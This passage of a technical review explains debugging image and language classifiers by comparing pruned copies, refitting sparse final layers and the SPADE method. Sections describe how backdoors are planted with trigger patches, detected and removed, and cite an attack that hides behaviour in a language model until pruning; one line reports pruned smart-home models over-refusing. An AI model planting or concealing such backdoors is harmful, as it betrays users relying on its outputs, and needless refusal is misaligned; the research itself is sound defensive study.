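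The unpruned model correctly classifies only 39.8% of the exemplars from 90% pruning, compared with 76.8% of all test images and 81.2% of non-exemplars. If those rates hold for the whole test set, the 5,136 exemplars include about 3,100 of the unpruned model's roughly 11,600 errors. Someone checking the exemplars would therefore find an error in about three images out of five, compared with one in four or five among random test images.

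Part of this gain follows from how the exemplars are defined. On every exemplar, the two groups have different most common labels, so at least one of those labels must be wrong. When the unpruned networks split 16 to 14 between two labels, at least 14 of the 30 are wrong whatever the true label is.

The comparison can only find faults that pruning changes, so the list omits the other 8,500 errors, including those that someone looking for a false cue would most want to see. For example, if a classifier and its pruned copy both label any animal on snow as a wolf, they agree on every husky in the snow, and none of those huskies becomes an exemplar.

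### What people saw in the exemplars

To find out what makes these images special, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, about half of them exemplars, without telling them which was which.

| Description | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong, or the image doesn't show enough to justify it | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects, so that several labels are reasonable | 59.2% | 39.5% |
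| The class is very close to other classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| A drawing, sculpture or other abstract version of the object | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Many exemplars are therefore poor tests of a network. If a photo shows both a canoe and a paddle but its ImageNet label names only one of them, a network that names the other hasn't failed in any way that matters. Exemplars from similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab or bassinet and cradle, are more promising, because the network may be unable to tell the two classes apart.

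An exemplar is only an input, so even a good one doesn't show which feature misled the network or where in the network the decision went wrong. Finding that out requires an experiment on the weights, such as restoring the weights in a class's circuit, as Zhang did.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

The last row of the ImageNet results, for float16, is a problem for the method. Float16 stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Rounding the weights to this format lowers accuracy by 0.03 points and deletes nothing important, yet it produces 2,019 exemplars, more than pruning 30% of the weights does.

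The likely explanation is that Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each compression method, so the float16 group differs from the unpruned group in its random starting weights as well as in the rounding. For most of the 2,019 images, the most common predicted label would probably change between any two groups of 30 networks.

A small calculation shows which images those are. Suppose each network independently answers "canoe" with probability p and "paddle" otherwise. Two groups of 30 such networks, with no pruning in either, then have different favorites

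- about half the time if p = 0.5,
- 24% of the time if p = 0.6,
- 2% of the time if p = 0.7.

So the noise comes from images on which the networks are nearly evenly split, as one would also expect them to be on a photo with two objects. A direct control would compare two groups of unpruned networks, but the table doesn't include that comparison. The closest row is float16.

If we allow roughly 2,000 exemplars for noise, noise could account for all of those found at 30% pruning and nearly all of those at 50%. That leaves about 1,000 more at 70% and about 3,100 at 90%, or 60% of the list. Heavy pruning evidently changes how networks treat some images, but nobody can identify those images from the list alone.

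The class results are better supported. The test has a 5% chance of flagging a class by luck, so it should flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if compression does nothing. It flagged 58 with float16 and 68 with 30% pruning, both close to 50, but 637 with 90% pruning. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes, it flagged two classes with 90% pruning and none with 70%, so those results could well be luck.

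### Pruned copies on noisy and corrupted images

Someone examining a particular network can avoid some of this noise by pruning it instead of training new ones. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeatedly pruned a trained network and retrained what was left, so each pruned copy came from a known original.

The researchers first checked whether the pruned copies still resembled the parent network. For each of 2,000 photos, they found the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the parent's answer and showed only those pixels to the other networks. The pruned copies still recognized the photos with confidence, but a separately trained network of the same type did not. When the researchers added random noise to the photos, the copies' answers also matched the parent's more often than the separate network's did. The resemblance weakened with more pruning, and at 98%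 pruning the pixel test no longer worked.

They then measured what they call prune potential, the largest share of weights that someone can remove while the error rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points. It depends heavily on the images used to measure the error:

| Network | Prune potential on ordinary images | On corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
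| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 (trained on ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% |

These are averages over many kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and changes of contrast. VGG16 and WRN16-8 both seem able to lose 98% of their weights when tested on ordinary images, but VGG16 can lose far fewer when tested on corrupted ones. For some kinds of noise, ResNet20's prune potential fell to almost zero, although people can still recognize the photos easily. Hooker and colleagues also found that the effect of pruning depended on the kind of corruption. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 64.1% on photos with altered brightness, but from 42.2% to 25.3% on photos with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

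Some weights that look useless on the ordinary test set therefore matter on unusual inputs, as the dog cues did in the invented wolf-and-dog network. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected distribution shifts may occur in use. The same results mean that a pruned copy will have trouble with noise that the original handles, so someone who prunes only to find weak spots has to run each suspicious input through the original before counting it as a failure.

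### Why some groups lose more than others

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much a group of examples can lose:

extra loss of group a ≤ ‖gₐ‖ × d + ½ × λₐ × d² + smaller terms

Here d is the distance between the original and pruned weights, which is the same for every group. Groups differ in their gradient gₐ, which measures how steeply the group's loss changes when the weights move, and in λₐ, which measures how sharply that slope can change.

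The average gradient tends to be larger for small groups. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. If one group has 900 examples with average gradient g₁ and another has 100 with average gradient g₂, then 900 × g₁ + 100 × g₂ = 0, so the small group's average gradient must be nine times as large as the big group's. The network has settled close to the best weights for the majority, and changing those weights can increase the loss more for the minority.

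The other quantity, λₐ, depends partly on how close the group's examples are to the border between two answers. If the network gives one answer a probability of p, the relevant factor is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, when p is 99%. This is consistent with the exemplars, many of which are photos that the networks classify with low confidence.

Tran and colleagues checked the theory on a network that classifies faces by ethnicity. The largest group, labelled White, made up 42% of the data, and its accuracy held steady or rose as they pruned the network. The group labelled Others, which made up 7%, started with much lower accuracy and lost much more. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, so pruning may still do little harm to a group with a large gradient. The "smaller terms" are also small only if pruning changes the weights slightly, which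 is doubtful when it removes 90% of them.

A speech recognition test from 2026 has the same pattern. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, retrained the small part that connects it to a language model, and counted errors per 100 words:

| Layers removed, out of 32 | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers |
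|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 |

After the first cut, the system improved on average but got worse for Black speakers, so a developer who looked only at the average would have approved it. By the last cut, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but Black speakers had about twice as many errors as Asian speakers both before and after pruning. The pruned copies mostly magnified an inequality that a developer could have measured in the original with recordings labelled by group. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and their statistical test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for random variation between training runs, so the rise of 0.9 points after the first cut is much less certain than the later rises.

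### Tests on language models

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exemplar method on text, with 30 networks per group, eight pruning methods and 9,840 training runs in total. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With the gentlest pruning method, exemplars made up 3% of BERT's test items at 20% pruning and 28% at 99%. With several harsher methods, they made up 66% at 99% pruning. That is roughly the share expected if the pruned networks gave the same one of three answers to every item, and a list of exemplars from such a network is useless.

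The exemplars' text was only slightly longer and harder than average, with up to 1.02 times the length and up to 1.06 times as many difficult words. With BERT, 80% to 100% of the most "influential" training examples were exemplars. But the measure of influence is the distance between the network's answer and the right one early in training, so it is largely another measure of difficulty. Tropeano and colleagues did not test large models that generate text.

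Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, tested pruned language models on maths problems. A model can write a different answer each time, so they allowed 2,048 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has many blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. After they removed 80% of the experts, it solved 235 of the 272 problems in the Minerva set, up from 226. It solved 23 problems that it had failed before pruning, and failed 14 that it had solved.

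The pruned model solved 23 problems that the original did not, which should not have happened if pruning simply made the model a little worse at everything. But chance also plays a part. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts has about a one-in-three chance of solving it within 2,048, so two runs of the same model would give different results 45% of the time. Song and Zheng warn that the pruned model may still solve a "lost" problem, only rarely, and that differences in grading make the comparison less certain.

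Their programming results are more useful for finding weak spots. Of the problems that the unpruned model had solved on every attempt, they picked the 14 on which it had written the longest answers. After they removed 30% of the units in one type of layer, the model solved those problems on only 30% of attempts, although it still solved each of them at least once. Success rates on a pruned copy can therefore rank problems that the unpruned model solves every time. Nobody has yet shown that the problems the pruned copy fails most often are the ones the unpruned model will fail when conditions change.

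Pruning can also produce particular kinds of error. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), pruned models that controlled household devices got the details of a command wrong before they lost its general intent, and heavy pruning could make them refuse too many requests. *Less Is More?* (2025) found that the choice of pruning method affected the fairness of models' summaries more than the choice of sample text used to guide the pruning. A weak spot that appears with only one pruning method may therefore be caused by that method.

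### Backdoors that outlast ordinary skill

The useful signal for detecting backdoors is an answer that stays the same after pruning, whereas the comparisons so far have relied on answers that change.

In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by adding a small patch to 1% of the training images and labelling those images as the attacker's chosen class. They then deleted the smallest weights in rounds of 20%. Up to about 90% pruning, the networks kept both their normal accuracy and the backdoor, so ordinary pruning did not remove it. Beyond 99%, normal accuracy fell much further than the backdoor's success rate. In one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on clean images fell to 11.38%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while the patch still produced the attacker's class 94.49% of the time. The backdoor probably survived because a patch that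 looks the same in every image takes very few weights to detect.

Those two numbers leave room for a duller explanation. A ruined network that gives the attacker's class for every image would be right on 10% of clean images and would seem to obey the trigger 100% of the time. The rest of the procedure provides better evidence:

1. After each round of pruning, train the pruned network for ten more steps to get a second version.
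2. Mix the weights of the two versions in different proportions, and find the highest error of any mixture. Subtract the average error of the two versions themselves. Chen and colleagues call the result the Trojan score.
3. Choose the pruned network with the highest score.
4. For every class, search for the smallest patch that makes this network give that class as its answer. The class that needs the smallest patch is the suspect.

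The search did not come back with an empty patch, as it should have if the network gave the attacker's class regardless. It also needs no real photos, because it can start from 100 images of random noise. Chen and colleagues compared it with the same search on the unpruned network:

| Network, dataset and trigger | Success of the patch recovered from the unpruned network | From the pruned network |
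|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, gray patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, colored patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, colored patch | 33.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, part of ImageNet, colored patch | 9.8%, wrong class | 98.7% |

The method is least reliable on clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and so are harder to notice. In 3 of 10 repeated runs on such an attack, the Trojan score picked the wrong pruned network. It also signalled a backdoor in 2 of 10 runs on data without one. The patch search may catch such false alarms, because in a clean network that Chen and colleagues checked, no class needed a much smaller patch than the others. When they tried a trigger that warps the whole image, the search failed on both networks unless they switched off part of the attack.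 The method also failed when they removed 40% of the weights per round instead of 20%.

The method doesn't need clean data, but the main version retrains on the poisoned training set after every round. It therefore suits a company that checks its own models better than someone who has downloaded a finished one. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that attackers can also exploit pruning, by planting behaviour that stays hidden in a language model until someone prunes it.

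### Removing a backdoor with a mask and its inverse

In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) try to cut out a network's backdoor and keep everything else. They assume the defender has the network and a few clean images but has never seen the trigger.

Their method learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each channel, which is the output of one image filter. The number s determines whether the channel is shared, and the number a determines which side it belongs to if it isn't:

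mask = σ(20(a − 0.5)) + s × σ(20(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = σ(20(0.5 − a)) + s × σ(20(a − 0.5))

The function σ turns large positive numbers into almost 1 and large negative ones into almost 0. If s is 1, both masks keep the channel. If s is 0 and a is 0.9, the mask keeps it and the inverse mask deletes it. The method then works as follows:

1. Using the clean images, adjust the numbers until the network works normally under the mask and fails under the inverse mask. The inverse mask now deletes channels that ordinary skill depends on.
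2. Search for a change to each clean image that makes the full network give a wrong answer and makes the network under the inverse mask give the same wrong answer. Since that second network has lost much of its ordinary skill, the change has to work through whatever is left, which should include the backdoor.
3. Adjust the mask so that the network gives the right answers even to the changed images. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

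Dunnett and colleagues tested this on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and share of poisoned images. The medians below include fine-pruning, which is an older pruning method, and FT-SAM, which is one of the best methods that retrain the weights instead of pruning them. Both kinds of loss are relative to the network's original accuracy on clean images.

| Method | Clean images per class | Trigger still works | Correct answers lost on images with the trigger | Correct answers lost on clean images |
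|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible masks | 2 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 2 | 29.5% | 66.5% | 3.2% |
| FT-SAM | 2 | 4.6% | 55.3% | 19.0% |
| Invertible masks | 100 | 4.2% | 21.2% | 6.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 12.4% | 36.7% | 0.4% |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 3.3% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

With two images per class, the masks disable the trigger about as well as FT-SAM and restore more of the right answers. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM is better on all three measures. The case for pruning is therefore strongest when clean data is scarce, but even then the network loses a sixth of its ordinary accuracy.

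The method also failed badly in some cases that the medians don't show. On ImageNette, a set of larger photos from ImageNet, a simple patch trigger still worked 90.1% of the time after treatment with ten images per class, and 63.0% of the time with 100. On vision transformers, the method nearly eliminated two attacks, but a third, whose trigger differs from image to image, still worked 67% to 73% of the time.

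The method is also sensitive to its settings, one of which controls how strongly it limits how many channels it may prune. When Dunnett and colleagues raised this setting from 10 to 15, the success rate of that same attack on an ordinary image network rose from 1.1% to 52.1%. A defender who has never seen the trigger couldn't measure this increase, so they wouldn't know to change the setting back.

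Dunnett and colleagues also let an attacker query the repaired network without limit and adjust the trigger in response. The adjusted triggers worked more than half the time in six of ten settings, and 98% of the time in the worst setting. These results don't prove that the old backdoor was still there, because an attacker with that much access can often fool a clean network too. Still, a low success rate for the original trigger isn't enough to show that the backdoor was removed.

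## Refitting the final layer with few features to find false cues

Comparing a network with its pruned copies identifies suspicious inputs but doesn't explain the errors. The last layer of a classifier is the easiest place to look for an explanation because it only multiplies and adds.

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 has two parts. All the layers except the last make up the feature extractor, which turns a photo into 2,048 numbers called features. The final layer then adds up a score for each class:

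score of a class = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈f₂₀₄₈ + b

The feature values f₁, f₂ and so on are the same for every class, but each class has its own weights and constant b. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A feature's contribution to a score is exactly its value times its weight. However, a network for 1,000 classes has about two million of these weights, and every class uses all 2,048 features.

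In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry keep the feature extractor unchanged and replace the final layer with one in which most weights are zero. On ImageNet, using about 20 to 30 features per class reduces accuracy only from 74.03% to 72.24%.

### How the elastic net chooses features

The new layer comes from a statistical method called the elastic net. For a single output, it looks for the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimize

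(1/2N) × Σ (xᵢ·β + β₀ − yᵢ)² + λ × [α × Σ|βⱼ| + (1 − α) × ½ × Σβⱼ²]

Here xᵢ is the list of features for training example i, yᵢ is the right answer and N is the number of examples. The first term measures how far the layer's outputs are from the right answers. For classification, a loss suited to choosing between classes replaces the squared error. The part in square brackets is a penalty on the weights. All features are first rescaled to have the same spread, because otherwise a feature with large values could affect the output through a small weight and incur little penalty.

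The absolute values |βⱼ| in the penalty make some weights exactly zero. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to 0 reduces the sum of absolute values by 0.1, the same as cutting one from 1.1 to 1.0. The first cut reduces half the sum of squares by only 0.005, while the second reduces it by 0.105, so a penalty on squares alone would leave many small weights in place.

The squares help when several features carry the same information. Suppose every wolf in the training photos of the invented wolf-and-dog example stands on snow and no dog does, so the snout and snow features always have the same value. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 then give the same answers and the same sum of absolute values. Half the sum of squares is 2 in the first two cases and 1 in the third, so the elastic net penalty is lower when both features are kept. Without the squares, the fit might drop the snow feature by chance,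 and a reader of the new layer would miss the false cue. Real features rarely match perfectly, so this protection is only partial.

The number α sets the balance between the two penalties, and λ sets their overall strength. The solver starts with a λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value. This produces a series of layers from empty to nearly dense. Computing the series for ImageNet takes about six hours on one graphics processor. To pick a layer, Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that data is within 5% of the best. They present the 5% as an illustration, and a reader concerned about rare inputs might want a stricter limit.

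*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) describes a later method that is generally more accurate at the same sparsity. It reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet using 0.24% of the final layer's weights, or about five features per class if the network has 2,048 features.

### Why a dense layer's largest weights mislead

It would be simpler to leave the original layer alone and read only its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested this by running each layer first with only its top features and then with only the others. They kept the top ten features for images and the top five for text:

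| Task | Dense, all features | Top only | Others only | Sparse, all features | Top only | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 55.35% | 57.87% | 82.47% | 82.33% | 50.00% |

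Guessing is right 10% of the time on the scenes and about 50% on the two text tasks. The problem is clearest on the film reviews, where the dense layer's top five features do little better than guessing when used alone, and removing them lowers accuracy by only 0.23 points. Reading those five would therefore reveal almost nothing about how the model reaches its answers. One of the top three responded to negative words, although the layer counted it as evidence of a positive review.

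In these text tasks, the top features in the sparse layers usually account for nearly all of the accuracy. But in three of the 12 toxicity tasks in the full results, the sparse layer's top five features also scored 50% on their own. It is safer to read the whole sparse layer, which has few enough features to make that practical.

### Can people predict what the sparse layer will do?

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the features to predict the model's behaviour. They used a different ResNet-50, made robust by training on images deliberately altered to fool it. Such networks are less accurate, but pictures of their features tend to be clearer. With a sparse final layer, this one was 57.65% accurate and used about 39 features per class.

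Annotators saw pictures of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, together with the features' weights. They then chose which of three photos the model would rate most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. In some tasks, the photo the model rated highest showed an object from another class, so guessing what the object was helped less. Accuracy on those tasks was 57.3% for the sparse layer and 30.6% for the dense one.

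The design explains part of the gap, since five features are a reasonable sample of 39 but a tiny one of 2,048. The task was also fairly easy, because the three photos came from well-separated parts of the model's ranking. The study still shows that people can learn something about a sparse layer from a handful of features, and almost nothing about a dense one, but it didn't test whether they could predict errors.

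### A toxicity filter and its "debiased" successor

The method's most striking finding came from Toxic-BERT, a version of BERT that classifies comments as toxic or harmless. Researchers already knew that the model treated mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity, but they had needed labels for the groups each comment mentioned to measure this.

Wong and colleagues looked for the same fault without those labels. They used LIME, the tool that revealed snow as the false cue in the wolf-and-husky experiment, to estimate how much each word raises or lowers a feature's activation. They averaged the estimates over many sentences and drew each feature's 30 strongest words as a word cloud. In the sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that count toward toxicity. For the ten features with the largest weights in the dense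 layer, the share was only 7.5%, which made the fault much harder to notice.

Debiased-BERT is a successor whose developers had tried to remove this bias. In its sparse layer, identity words no longer counted toward toxicity but made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against it. To test the effect of such words, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as harmless. The original Debiased-BERT classified 62.2% of the altered comments as harmless, so the fault found through the refitted layer was also present in the original.

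The exact percentages warrant some caution. In the paper's three examples, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell by 0.03 to 0.06, just enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. If many of the comments were that close to the threshold, a small change in score could reclassify most of them. Adding a neutral word such as "table" would have shown how much of the effect came from the meaning of the word the paper added, but the paper doesn't report such a control. It also doesn't report how many of the comments the original model classified as harmless before the change.

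Other attempts at debiasing have also had limited success, so it is plausible that this one failed. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several debiasing methods in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* and found that relabelling the biased training data worked better.

### False cues in photos

Image features can't be identified by counting words, so Wong and colleagues asked people to name them. They went back to an ordinary ResNet-50 and chose 1,000 pairs of classes that shared an important feature. For each pair, annotators saw the three photos from each class that activated the feature most. They described any pattern shared by all six photos and judged whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Using two classes helps rule out irrelevant patterns, because six photos from a single class, such as snorkels, would have many things in common that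 are unrelated to the feature.

Annotators found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one, and they judged a smaller share of the patterns to be false cues. The false cues they found included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Wong and colleagues then pasted fences and water into photos of other things. The sparse model consistently classified the edited photos as "ballplayer" or "snorkel", but the original model did so only in some cases.

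Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, object that photos from two classes can still have several things in common, and that annotators had no way to tell which of them activates the feature. They therefore added heatmaps and versions of the photos in which a program had exaggerated the feature. For one feature, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the exaggerated photo showed that the wires were what mattered. They also left the final layer dense and ranked features by

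importance = weight × average feature value over photos that the model assigns to the class

The ranking depends on both a feature's weight and how strongly the feature is usually active. Workers judged the top five features for each of 232 classes and called 160 of the 1,160 features false cues.

### Tracing an error to one feature

A linear final layer also makes it possible to divide an error into exact parts. If the network answers "maraca" for a photo with another label, feature i contributes this much to the mistake:

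γᵢ = (weight for "maraca" − weight for the right class) × fᵢ

Apart from the constants b, these contributions add up to the gap between the two scores. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.8 and one feature has a value of 2, with a weight of 0.6 for the wrong class and 0.1 for the right one. Its γ is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0, so setting that feature to zero puts the right class ahead by 0.2.

Wong and colleagues did this for the hardened ResNet-50 and found that zeroing the single worst feature corrected 5,673 errors, or 26% of the total, though the main text gives the share as "over 30%". They showed annotators 1,330 of these misclassified photos without labels. Annotators thought the worst feature matched the photo in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought it matched better than the top feature for the right class.

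In most of these errors, the feature was reacting to something people could also see. One photo contained red tips, which the model treated as evidence of maracas. Adding training photos of maracas without red tips may fix such an error. Some of the errors may be due to questionable labels, as with the canoe and the paddle, because a photo can contain what the "wrong" feature detects. The calculation requires the correct answer, so it explains errors that someone has already found.

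The sparse layer helps predict which classes the model will confuse. The more features two classes share in that layer, the more often the model mixes them up. "Pier" and "suspension bridge" shared at least five features, and the model confused them 16% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other.

### Does the original have the same fault?

Moakhar and colleagues designed SPADE, the subject of the next section, partly because explanations of a refitted network may not hold for the original. The results for film reviews show how much this can matter. Wong and colleagues used the word clouds to choose a word to replace in a sentence, such as "likable" with "irritating". The replacement reversed the sparse model's verdict 73.1% of the time but the dense model's only 52.2% of the time. (Most such reversals are not errors, since an irritating character is worse than a likable one. They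 test whether the features have been read correctly.)

A refit can also remove the fault that someone is looking for. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this on purpose. They kept the feature extractor and fitted a new final layer, with an absolute-value penalty, on a small dataset in which the false cue no longer went with the answer. The table gives accuracy on the group of examples where each model did worst, and on average:

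| Task | False cue | Worst group, before | After | Average, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral to another | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Identity groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

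The features were the same before and after refitting, so much of the reliance on false cues came from the final layer's weights. Wong and colleagues refit on the original training data, where a false cue still helps, so their sparse layers are more likely to keep it. They could still drop it, though, so a fault that doesn't show up in the refitted layer may still be in the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about all simplified stand-ins, saying that failing to find a mechanism for deception in one does not show that the original model is safe.

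Conversely, a fault in the features can survive the refit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that the refitted models could still depend on false cues.

Later researchers have tested suspected cues on unaltered networks. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found 322 false cues in 233 ImageNet classes without making the final layer sparse, and collected real photos that showed a cue without the object. Several standard classifiers labelled bird feeders, and some bees on a feeder, as hummingbirds, and graffiti as freight cars. For 100 of the cues, the researchers measured how often a classifier assigns the class a higher probability for a real photo of it than for a photo with only the cue. A classifier that ignored the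 cues would score 1. ConvNeXt-L, which has 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 0.803, and a version with more varied training data scored 0.910. These scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers kept only photos that had fooled at least two of four other classifiers.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated a more careful version of the "christianity" test. A language model proposes patterns that might be false cues, and a program checks which of them go with a label in the training data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the program measures the average change in the classifier's probability:

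change = probability of the suspect label after the edit − probability before it

This avoids the threshold problem because it counts small and large changes at their true size. Of ten patterns present in the sentence-comparison data, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. On two collections of film reviews, the method found no false cue that the classifier used. The method can find only cues that someone can write as a rule about the text, whereas a sparse layer might reveal one that nobody thought to propose.

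### How far to trust the names of features

The sparse layer reduces the number of features people have to interpret, but each feature is still the output of a dense network with dozens of layers. People have to interpret it using pictures or word clouds, and their interpretation can be wrong.

The pictures in the annotator studies came from feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates a feature as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network in which such pictures are misleading. They added a few units that detect whether the input is a real photo or a synthetic image. One unit responded to feathers in real photos, but its visualization showed a donut. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but they also found that ordinary networks process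 visualizations largely along different paths from real photos.

Word clouds depend on the text used to make them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT's final layer that seemed to represent song titles, judging by the sentences that activated it most. It actually encoded something far more complex, and its apparent meaning depended on the dataset. Someone could easily make the same mistake with a feature of Toxic-BERT after looking at only one collection of comments. *Position* (2026) recommends testing an interpretation on new kinds of input where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing false cues should fail.

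A cue can also be spread over several features. In one hardened ResNet-50, a search through the five most important single features for "hummingbird" missed the bird feeder cue. Neuhaus and colleagues found it in the same network by looking for combinations of features that vary together.

Another approach is to decide in advance what the features mean. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input for named concepts, such as "has wings", and bases its answer on those scores. But the scores can carry other information too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the concept labels between training examples, which makes them meaningless, and retraining the model. A model that used only the concepts should then do no better than guessing. In the paper's tests, one popular type, which learns its concepts without human labels, leaked a lot of information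 about the classes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear detectors for named concepts can be very accurate while relying heavily on things that tend to appear with the concept. For example, a "snorkel" detector that responds to water would pass an ordinary accuracy test, and its name would make the false cue look like the real concept.

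## Pruning for one input to explain one error

A refitted final layer has to work for every photo, so it can lose a fault that the original network has. SPADE, a method by Moakhar and colleagues, leaves the original network unchanged and prunes a copy, which has to work for only one photo. The user picks a photo that the network got wrong and prunes the copy until little remains except what the network uses on that photo. The user then runs an existing explanation tool on the pruned copy.

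### How SPADE prunes

1. Make many altered versions of the photo by cropping it, changing its colors or masking part of it. One experiment used 10,240 versions per photo.
2. Run them all through the full network, and record what goes into each layer and what comes out.
3. For each layer separately, find a set of weights, most of them zero, that turns the recorded inputs into nearly the same outputs.
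4. Put these weights into the copy and run the explanation tool on it.

Step 3 looks for the new weights W′ that minimize

‖W′X − Y‖², with at most K × S nonzero weights in W′

Here X holds the layer's recorded inputs, Y holds its recorded outputs, K is the number of weights in the layer and S is the share of weights to keep. The formula does not include the correct label, so the method works the same way on right and wrong answers. The method also lets the remaining weights take new values to make up for the deleted ones.

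The altered versions help the copy work on close variants of the photo instead of only on one exact set of pixels. The pruning program also needs that many examples for its matrix calculations.

To see why this might help, imagine a polysemantic neuron that computes 2 × flame + 2 × match head. In a photo of an unlit match, the flame input is zero, so SPADE can delete the flame weight without changing the neuron's output. In the pruned copy, the neuron responds only to match heads.

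### Saliency maps, feature visualization and two wrong "lighters"

Moakhar and colleagues used SPADE with two kinds of tool, saliency maps and feature visualization. The simplest way to make a saliency map is to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the class score. Another method, occlusion, covers one rectangle of the photo at a time and measures how far the network's confidence falls.

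Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, normally without reference to any particular photo. If the neuron is polysemantic, the image may blend several of the things it responds to or show only one.

Moakhar and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with a small network that decides whether a point lies inside either of two circles. Feature visualization of the output neuron always produced points near the center of the larger circle. After they pruned the network for a point in the smaller circle, the visualization revealed that circle too.

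In the paper's example with real photos, an ImageNet network labelled both a matchstick and a spotlight "lighter, igniter". The visualization of the "lighter" neuron in the full network gave no useful hint about either mistake. It showed match heads after the network was pruned for the matchstick photo, and flames after it was pruned for the spotlight photo.

If these pictures are right, the two errors have different causes despite sharing the same wrong label, so fixing one may not fix the other. Moakhar and colleagues say only that match heads and flames may be false cues. They did not, for example, paint out the match head to see whether the label changed. A person also had to find both errors first, because SPADE does not detect mistakes.

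### Testing the maps with planted triggers

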